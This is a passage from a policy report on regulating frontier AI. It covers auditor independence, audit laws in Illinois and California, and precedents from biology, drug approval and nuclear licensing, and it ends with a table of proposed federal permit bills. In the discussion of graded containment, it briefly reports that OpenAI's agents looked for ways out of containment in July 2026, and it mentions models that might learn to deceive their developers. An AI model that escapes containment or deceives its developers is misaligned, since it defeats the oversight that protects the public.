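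The result is harder to apply to AI because nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A technician can retest the same drain to learn whether the auditor lied, but two honest reviewers could disagree about these AI risks. Where an agreed test exists, repeating it should be easier with AI than with sewage, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model, while the water in a drain changes by the hour. A government could rerun a fifth of an auditor's hacking tests on the saved copy and compare the scores.

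Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a factory. Honest audits of AI developers might change much less if nobody could act on bad findings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, can keep a product off the market. It used that power badly with the 737 MAX because it relied on the manufacturer to do much of the checking.

The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an aircraft. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit whose members approved designs on the FAA's behalf. They had excellent access and in theory represented the government, but Boeing paid and managed them.

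The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made it much more powerful during development without clearly explaining the change to the FAA, and persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, but one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. A House committee later found that Boeing had not given this result to the FAA.

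False sensor readings triggered flight-control software on two new Boeing 737 MAX planes, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model for 20 months. A House committee found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing safety certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure.

The case shows that reviewers with the power to block can use it well only if they get the information they need. It doesn't show that delegation always fails. American airlines had an excellent safety record during most of the decades in which the FAA delegated work, and the FAA's own engineers might have missed the fault too. In late 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do its work, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

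Unlike Boeing's employees, an evaluator embedded in an AI company would have an outside employer. To keep that advantage, the evaluator would need a way to report directly to the government without first asking the project's managers.

According to Khan, Anthropic has proposed an AI testing system modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Like the FAA, an AI regulator with too few staff would be tempted to let the developer do the testing.

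### Money, staff and secrets

Sexton's proposal to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million also has support on the right. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, calls for the same amount, as did the first draft of the Great American AI Act, a House proposal.

| | $15 million a year | $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| For each of five developers | $3 million | $20 million |
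| For each review, at 30 reviews a year | $0.5 million | $3.3 million |
| Staff, if each costs $500,000 with overheads | 30 | 200 |
| Staff for each developer | 6 | 40 |

The number of reviews and the staff costs are assumptions, and the figures leave nothing for CAISI's other work, such as writing standards. Six people could run a good set of tests on a finished model. But they would struggle to follow a developer's internal use all year, given that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on a single incident.

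Testing a model is far cheaper than training it, so money for computing matters less than it might seem. Khan expects that, with a budget of $100 million, the hard parts would be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay much more and building secure computing centres for classified work. Rules that allow faster hiring would help CAISI fill posts but wouldn't close the pay gap.

Reviewers need classified information for some tests. If a model describes a step in building a nuclear weapon, for example, a reviewer without a clearance may be unable to tell whether the description is correct, and so whether it is dangerous. Sexton expects that getting this information would be more cumbersome for private auditors than for a government agency. Government testers don't get it automatically either. Khan points out that CAISI's staff would need clearances and a formal channel for getting it from the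 intelligence agencies.

Khan also questions whether the country needs private auditors. The federal government uses private assessors to check cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, and might be ready sooner than an audit industry that barely exists. Khan accepts that the work would grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, and that a mixture of government and private assessors might then be reasonable.

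Even supervising private auditors costs money. In 2025 California officials estimated that a bill to create a register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate, made before legislators changed the bill, is between a third and two-thirds of CAISI's budget.

### The laws in Illinois and California

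*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent yearly audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The X Radio reported that legislators postponed the audits from 2027, and clarified what qualifications auditors need and how company secrets are protected after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

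The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent an obvious bribe but not the problem in Gujarat, since a developer can still hire a different auditor next year.

The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read that material on site and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions could be sensible for a file describing how to steal the weights, but a developer could also use them to make a thorough audit very tedious.

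Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions and sends the attorney general a redacted copy as well. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The larger fine is at most 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

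The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety plan, and assesses its internal controls. It doesn't decide whether a model is safe, so a developer with an undemanding plan could pass every year. The audit is also annual rather than tied to model releases, so it might come eleven months after a launch.

SB 813, one of two laws California passed in September, creates the state's version of the IVO. By January 2028 a state agency must write criteria for recognising auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge its clients market rates but may not tie the fee to its findings. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but a developer might do so because the law makes an audit under its standards relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over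 harm.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law. They may not examine systems they helped to build, and their reports must describe anything they could not assess, including gaps in their access. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

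AB 1405 restricts audit staff's past jobs with the developer more than their future ones. An auditor cannot assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. But the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars staff from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. An earlier version barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, but the final law omits this rule.

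Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards and a register might lend credibility to poor auditors. The law partly addresses the concern about credibility by requiring a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It also requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where they exist, but this does little to resolve the lack of standards. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects California's laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits.

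### Dependence on clients

The usual objection to private auditors is that a handful of developers would supply all their income. Evidence from finance suggests that this matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of the ratings that two credit agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

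A simple calculation shows why licensing may not be enough. Suppose an auditor has n clients that pay equal fees. If it writes an honest bad report, it loses that client and keeps n − 1. If it lies, it keeps all n unless the government repeats the tests, which happens with probability b. In that case the government finds the lie and withdraws the licence, so the auditor loses everyone. On average a liar keeps (1 − b)·n clients. Honesty therefore pays when

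n − 1 > (1 − b)·n, which simplifies to b·n > 1

If the government repeats 20% of tests, as in Gujarat, the auditor needs more than five clients to earn more by reporting honestly than by reporting falsely. The country has about five frontier developers, so even an auditor that worked for all of them would earn about the same either way. For an auditor with two clients, the government would need to repeat more than half of the tests. Repeat tests could never deter an auditor with a single client, because an honest report would already lose it all its business.

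Large fines for false reports would change the result, as would reviewers who felt it was wrong to file them. A big accounting firm with thousands of other clients would also have far more to lose from a false report, though it would have to hire the technical experts.

The more reliable remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. If a public body assigns the auditor and pays it from a levy on all developers, the auditor no longer loses a client by reporting honestly, and even occasional checks give it a reason to be honest. The small number of developers then helps, because the government could afford to repeat part of every audit. Khan also suggests rotating auditors, but this does little if only two or three firms are qualified and each expects to get the client back.

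Government reviewers can also become too close to the industry, because they may want jobs in it and need its help to design tests. Khan warns that if companies supply the methods and the measurements, a public agency could end up officially approving the industry's own standards. She would have the agency publish its methods, get them checked independently and keep the final say over them.

### Political use

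Government reviewers pose a different danger, political favouritism, which worries both Sexton and the Cato Institute. A reviewer with a lawful veto could issue orders like the one against Fable 5 more often, or approve a dangerous model from a company the president liked.

Private auditors offer only partial protection. An IVO's staff don't work for the president, but the government issues their licence, and under the FRONTIER Act a cabinet secretary would still decide whether to stop a model. The auditor's findings would constrain the secretary mainly if they were public, because overruling them would then be embarrassing.

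Separating the tester from the official who decides would also help when the tester is a government body. Sexton wants evaluations to be as transparent as practicable and decisions to expire after a fixed time. A legislature could also require the official to give written reasons and let the developer challenge them in court. These rules would not stop a determined administration, but they would give a judge something to compare its decision with. If the decisive evidence were classified, however, the public would see little of it, and the developer might not see it either.

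## Pauses and licences in biology, medicine and nuclear power

Nobody has run a permit system for frontier AI, but American officials have decided for decades which drugs companies may sell and which reactors they may switch on. Biologists have also worked under two pauses, one they called themselves and one the government imposed. These cases give some idea of how long reviews take, how pauses end and what reviewers miss, though the comparison is limited because AI models differ from viruses and reactors.

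### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. This would produce recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that the virus's genes could end up in E. coli, a bacterium that laboratories grow in bulk and that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work.

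Two years later, other researchers had an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from almost any source. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that in July the group asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself. Researchers could continue other gene splicing, but the group asked them to think carefully before using animal DNA.

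The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Neither condition was precise, and nobody had the job of deciding when either was met. But the group also called for an international meeting in early 1975, which in practice gave the pause an end date.

Many scientists protested, yet everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No inspectors enforced it. A scientist who broke the moratorium in secret would have gained little, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it.

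About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to review their own field. The activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that the biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

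The biologists disagreed about nearly everything, including how to rank the experiments by danger. They knew very little about the hazards, and they had deferred the experiments that might have told them more. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, helped solve this problem by promoting biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could then proceed without first proving that an experiment was harmless. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts and government agencies might treat an accident, which by Fredrickson's account made the scientists more determined to agree on rules themselves.

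On the last morning they voted for a final statement that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed it. The pause had lasted about seven months. The next day a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

NIH published full guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). They also assigned a level of biological containment. EK1 allowed the standard laboratory strain of E. coli. EK2 required a strain weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required researchers to confirm that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

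NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the guidelines, and other agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories comply. NIH therefore both funded and regulated the research, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff considered an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the work, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time and later wrote the history quoted above, preferred guidelines partly because NIH could revise them quickly. NIH eased them in January 1979, after experiments with E. coli had caused no harm, and handed much of the enforcement to universities.

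*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, and concludes that the people who saw no risk were right. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge the meeting by what nobody could have known in 1975. Both views are reasonable, but the harmless outcome is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because they would have looked just as successful if they had done nothing. The case is better evidence about economic effects, since a short pause followed by four years of gradually better-informed rules did not prevent biotechnology from becoming a large industry.

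NIH is still revising those rules. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural germs (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). It took comments until 19 October. Under the draft, an institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance of its compliance every four years, according to a comparison from NIH (2026).

AI developers share the biologists' main problem, that they often cannot measure a danger before creating it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it. Graded containment is therefore a useful precedent. A regulator could require the equivalent of P4 for a model with unknown abilities and relax the requirement as evidence came in. But unlike the biologists' weakened bacteria,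 OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of containment in July 2026. An escape rate measured on one model is also less likely to hold for its successor than a survival rate measured on one batch of bacteria is to hold for the next batch.

The voluntary part transfers less well to frontier AI. There are fewer frontier AI developers than there were molecular biology laboratories, which should make agreement easier. Their data centres are also much easier to spot than gene-splicing experiments. But an AI company can profit from a model without publishing anything about it, and no single funder can cut off its funding. Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work on issues "beset with economic self-interest".

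### Gain-of-function research

The government called the next pause. In 2012 two teams published experiments that altered the bird flu virus H5N1 until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Such gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The work could help to identify dangerous mutations in the wild, but it also created a virus that might start a pandemic if it escaped. Concern grew after a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, unrelated to the ferret experiments.

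In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that researchers expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more transmissible or more harmful. The pause, meant to allow discussion, affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions. During the pause, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and took advice from a federal biosecurity board. It published guidance for a new review system in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause that December, after 38 months, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own version of that system.

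Under the new system, an agency that wanted to fund an experiment on an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" had to refer it to a review group at HHS. The group had reviewed only four projects by July 2025. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the HHS office that coordinates the reviews, gives the results:

| Referred to the group | What the group decided | What happened to the money |
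|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects, both stopped by the 2014 pause) | Acceptable, with changes to reduce the risk | Released in 2019 |
| 2019 | The riskiest part was not acceptable | Funded without that part |
| 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | No part funded |

The first two projects were already funded when the pause began in October 2014, so the researchers waited more than four years to do the paused part of their work.

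*High Risk Research* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports that NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year on certain dangerous germs and toxins. Four reviews is a small number by comparison, but most of those projects presumably did nothing to make a germ more dangerous, so the gap doesn't prove that the system missed any that did. However, the review group saw only the projects that the funding agency sent it. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) says that NIH kept funding experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause and that the HHS group never vetted them afterwards. GAO criticises the secrecy of the process. In 2023 it urged HHS to standardise the terms it uses to identify these projects and to explain how it applies its criteria, but HHS had done neither by December 2025.

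The Biden administration's broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump superseded it with an executive order directing agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and the White House science office to write new rules within 120 days. Universities had already prepared for the old policy, and four days after the order, NIH was the only agency that had told them anything about the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

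The new rules are dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, reported that about 40 projects were still on hold in September, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of disaster the order was meant to prevent. Some of the halted projects studied antibodies.

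The 2026 policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including any that help a germ spread or evade the immune system. It applies to every biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban need a ruling that it doesn't from a single independent board serving all the agencies, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* and ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But scientists and universities are still the first to judge whether their work is dangerous, so the board may see little more than the old group did.

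Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter rules, told the source cited by Huxiu (虎嗅网) that the policy's wording is so vague that it could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy will discourage infectious disease research in general.

After twelve years of argument, experts still disagree about whether the experiments are worth doing. The eight experts GAO interviewed split evenly on whether this research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Seven could not name any illness or outbreak that had definitely come from it. The eighth was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though others consider a natural origin plausible. A pause gives people time to collect evidence but doesn't guarantee that they will agree on what it means.

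The long delay would be a much bigger problem in AI. A 38-month pause that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have ended in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Officials would have finished the rules for a model that nobody at the frontier still used. Funding bans would also do little in AI, because private investors pay for frontier models. Even in biology, the 2026 policy leaves most privately funded work to a future law.

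On the other hand, a regulator would find AI developers much more easily than laboratories doing dangerous research. Thousands of laboratories handle germs, and from outside, one that makes a virus more dangerous looks like one that makes a vaccine. But biologists can name the failure they fear, an infected worker or a leak, and can often predict which trait an experiment should produce. Developers who improve a model's general programming ability may not know that they have also made it better at breaking into computers. A permit law that relied on developers to refer their own dangerous models would probably have the same weakness as the HHS system. Compute thresholds have many faults, but a developer has less freedom to decide whether they apply.

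### Drug trials and drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses opposite default rules for testing a drug and selling it. A company that wants to give people a new drug for the first time sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The company may start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that blocks or halts the trial. Some AI bills copy this waiting period.

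FDA staff can impose a hold on a clinical trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable risk, if the doctors running it aren't qualified, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge. They can also halt a trial that has already begun. A trial can normally go ahead unless the FDA objects, but under a hold the company must wait for permission. The FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days once the company has answered every objection, but if it is late the company must keep waiting.

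*Investigational New Drug Applications* (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016) looked at about 1,400 first applications from one year and found that the FDA had put about 9% of them on hold. The other 91% could start trials within about a month, a short delay given that the trials often take more than six years.

Those trials expose more people as the evidence improves. The first usually has a few dozen volunteers, and the last ones may have thousands of patients. The company then applies to sell the drug, and this time it needs the FDA's explicit approval. Doctors, chemists and statisticians at the agency examine the application and often reanalyse the raw data. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete, then aims to decide within ten months of accepting it for review, or six if the drug looks like an important advance. Even if the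 FDA misses that target, the company can't sell the drug until it is approved.

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor and was worried partly about nerve damage. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

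Thalidomide, which injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, is the standard example of what can happen when a government lets a dangerous product onto the market. It also shows that a reviewer can prevent a disaster without predicting it. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration, had no evidence that it caused birth defects, but she refused to accept a weak application. The months of delay gave doctors in other countries time to discover the harm.

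But her refusal applied only to sales. Richardson-Merrell had already handed out more than two million tablets to American doctors for what it called research, and at least 17 children in the United States were born with thalidomide injuries. In 1962 Congress required explicit approval before sale, proof that a drug works, and consent from the people in trials. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap.

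The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year before the 1962 law tightened the rules and 16 a year after it. Peltzman argued that the missing drugs were about as good as the ones that arrived, so patients had lost far more than they had gained. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain over the same decade and found that nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. People began to speak of a "drug lag".

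These studies are stronger evidence of a delay than of its cause. New drugs were becoming rarer before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries, and some of the missing drugs probably didn't work. The comparison with Britain addresses part of this problem, since British companies would have faced the same shortage of easy discoveries.

Better evidence came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Review times, which had often exceeded two years, fell to about one. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2005) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. Hiring more reviewers therefore seems to have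 reduced the harm from delay without increasing the harm from unsafe drugs by nearly as much.

The FDA's review deadlines may have done some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the agency approved many drugs in the last weeks before a deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers short of time approve some applications they would otherwise have questioned.

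The staged trial is the part of drug regulation most useful for AI. A developer could release a model to a few hundred people, then a few thousand, and a reviewer could stop the release. But stages protect people less well from AI than from drugs. A bad drug mostly harms those who take it, so a trial with 50 volunteers can injure 50 people, while one person with access to a dangerous model might harm millions who never used it.

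Medicine also has much better ways to measure danger than AI does. Companies can test a compound in cells and animals before any person takes it, doctors know to look for liver damage and heart problems, and a randomised trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. These methods still fail sometimes. In a London trial in 2006, which the regulator had approved, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after a dose 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in monkeys. AI testers don't have even an imperfect equivalent of animal testing, since a smaller model may lack the ability they are worried about.

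A drug also stays the same after testing, while a developer may change its model every few weeks and would need a rule about which changes require a new trial. A company can recall a drug because the tablets come in numbered batches from known factories, but nobody can recall published model weights. The FDA has the harder job in one respect, because it handles well over a thousand new trial applications a year, while an AI reviewer would deal with only about five frontier developers.

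### Nuclear power

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant in the United States needs the regulator's explicit approval before it pours the foundations and again before it runs the reactor. Under the traditional procedure, which dates from 1954, it applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report that describes the site, the design, possible accidents and how the plant would withstand them. When construction is nearly finished, the company submits a final report on what it has built and applies for an operating licence.

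Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the reports, and a separate committee of experts advises on them. Until 1975 the reviewers belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power. Congress split the agency because of that conflict of interest, which resembled the one Chargaff saw at NIH.

Nuclear safety reports contain numbers that reviewers can check. For example, the company has to calculate what would happen if the largest cooling pipe broke, and show that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F. Engineers know how that metal behaves, so they can do most of the calculation before construction starts.

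Even so, the calculations made reactors look safer than they were. A government study in 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each year that a reactor ran. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 years in total when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. If the estimate had been right, the chance of such an accident by then would have been only about 2.5%. The safety reports had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, but at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

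The NRC then stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong. It allowed one new plant to load fuel and test at low power in February 1980, and another to run at full power that August. Existing plants mostly kept running. Even for full-power operation, the pause lasted less than a year and a half, much less than the one in gain-of-function research. This was probably partly because the NRC was investigating a particular accident and already had the staff and legal powers to change its rules.

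The longer effect was on plants still under construction. The NRC required new equipment and procedures, and builders had to tear out and redo finished work. Reactors that opened around 1970 had typically taken five or six years to build, while many that opened in the late 1980s had taken more than ten. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that plants under construction at the time of the accident cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest. Most of those finished earlier had cost less than $2,500.

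A company could also build a plant and then be unable to use it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion, but local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. The NRC licensed it for full power in 1989, after the owner had agreed with the state to close it. The government responded that year by offering a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction. The NRC then checks that the finished plant matches the approved design.

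Georgia Power was the first company to complete reactors with a combined licence, at its Vogtle plant. Its group applied in 2008 and got the licence nearly four years later, in 2012. Construction took more than a decade. The two reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Much of the overrun came from unfinished designs, badly made parts and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

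People have argued for forty years about how much licensing adds to the cost of nuclear power. The direct cost is noticeable but not decisive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing one design for approval. Changes that regulators make to requirements during construction may matter more. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that stricter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. Delay also adds interest. A company that has borrowed $5 billion at 8% for a finished plant pays $400 million for each year it waits to operate it.

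*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes less of the rise in costs to regulation. It found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as engineering and supervision, and that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. It also found that workers on recent projects installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than the industry expected.

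The two sides disagree partly because they classify the same costs differently. If a builder hires more supervisors to document every weld for the NRC, one study may count this as a management cost and another as a regulatory one. South Korea also licenses reactors, yet Lovering and colleagues found that its costs fell over time as its companies repeatedly built the same few designs. This suggests that reactors can be licensed and still be affordable, but that changing the rules or the design halfway through a project can make them unaffordable. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which may shorten the wait for a licence but won't speed up construction.

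Nuclear power is the closest of these cases to AI in physical scale. Belfield expected frontier training to need data centres that use as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce, and counted only five to ten companies that a regulator would have to watch. The AI supply chain may be easier to watch than the nuclear one, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each kind of equipment on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually approve training runs in advance, after reading a safety case like the one a reactor builder submits.

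Reviewers of an AI model could calculate much less in advance than reviewers of a nuclear reactor. Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will get, but there is no equation for whether a model will learn to deceive its developer, and Smith points out that even leading developers have found new abilities and safety problems after release. Three Mile Island suggests that operators can be surprised even by a machine they understand well. Designers understand AI models far less well, so a safety report written before a model is trained should count for less than one written before a reactor is built.

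Reactors also change slowly. One that opened in 1975 may still run today on much the same design, so the NRC has decades to learn from small faults, while an AI reviewer would have only months. But a mistaken delay could be cheaper in AI than in nuclear power, because a finished reactor earns nothing without a licence, whereas a developer awaiting review of a model can use the same chips to serve customers or train something else.

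The dispute over costs is a reason to settle the requirements before a developer commits its money. Under a two-step permit, a developer could spend billions on training and then face a refusal, as at Shoreham. A combined permit would reduce that risk, but only if the reviewer knew before training what a safe model would look like, and nobody knows that yet. Approving a training run in stages is probably the nearest workable equivalent.

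The last column of the table describes American frontier AI developers as they now operate, without a permit law.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Drugs | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered the pause or review? | A new technique and a scientist's warning | Ferret experiments and laboratory lapses | A plan to test or sell a drug | A plan to build or run a reactor | The developer's own thresholds |
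| What stopped? | Two kinds of experiment | Federal money for some virus research | The trial or the sale | Construction or operation | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Who reviewed? | The scientists, then NIH | Advisers, then an HHS group | FDA staff | NRC staff and expert advisers | Mostly the developer |
| If nobody decided? | The pause continued | The pause continued | Trials began after 30 days, but sales waited | The company waited | The developer goes ahead |
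| What ended the wait? | A vote after seven months | A new review system after 38 months | Thirty days for most trials, about a year for sale | A licence, after nearly four years at Vogtle | The developer's decision |
| What happened afterwards? | Rules eased from 1979, with no known harm | Four reviews by 2025, then a new pause and a ban | Faster reviews after 1992 | Costs rose steeply in America but fell in South Korea | Too early to say |
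| How many actors? | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | Thousands of laboratories | Well over a thousand trial applications a year | A few dozen companies | About five leading developers |
| Physical traces? | Few | Few | Factories and numbered batches | Very large | Large for training, almost none for copied weights |
| Speed of change? | Months to years | Years | Years | Decades | Weeks to months |
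| Known failure modes? | Guesses that proved wrong | Infection, leak or theft | Many, from long experience | Many, some learned from accidents | Some, with new ones appearing |
| Can anyone measure the danger beforehand? | Hardly | Partly, from the planned trait | Partly, in animals and small trials | Largely, by calculation | Poorly before training, partly afterwards |

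## How proposed laws would decide on a permit

Under American drug law, a trial can start if the regulator doesn't respond, but a finished drug can't be sold until the regulator approves it. Some AI bills before Congress would likewise make a developer wait for the government's answer, while others would let it go ahead until an official or a judge stopped it.

A permit law must specify which stage of development it covers, what triggers a review, who decides, how long they have, and what happens if they miss the deadline. It must also specify who has to prove what, which conditions the authority can attach to a permit, how a developer can appeal, and what the penalties are. A mistake in one of these can make the rest ineffective. For example, a bill with a demanding safety standard could still stop nothing if it gave the reviewer three days and treated a missed deadline as approval.

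The table covers the first five choices for the main federal proposals.

| Proposal | What the government controls | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development and release | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to press reports | A new department | None in the sponsors' summary | Work stays stopped |
| American AI Security Act | First release, and release after a substantial change | Commerce Department rules | National Security Agency (NSA) | 30 days, plus 30 more | The developer may release |
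| S. 2938 | Release | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Energy Department, which tests but gives no pass or fail | None | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release and internal use, but only by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | None before release | The developer goes ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models already running | Risk of catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | None before release | The developer goes ahead |
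| Anthropic's draft | Models already in development or use | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | None before release | The developer goes ahead |

### Deadlines and proof

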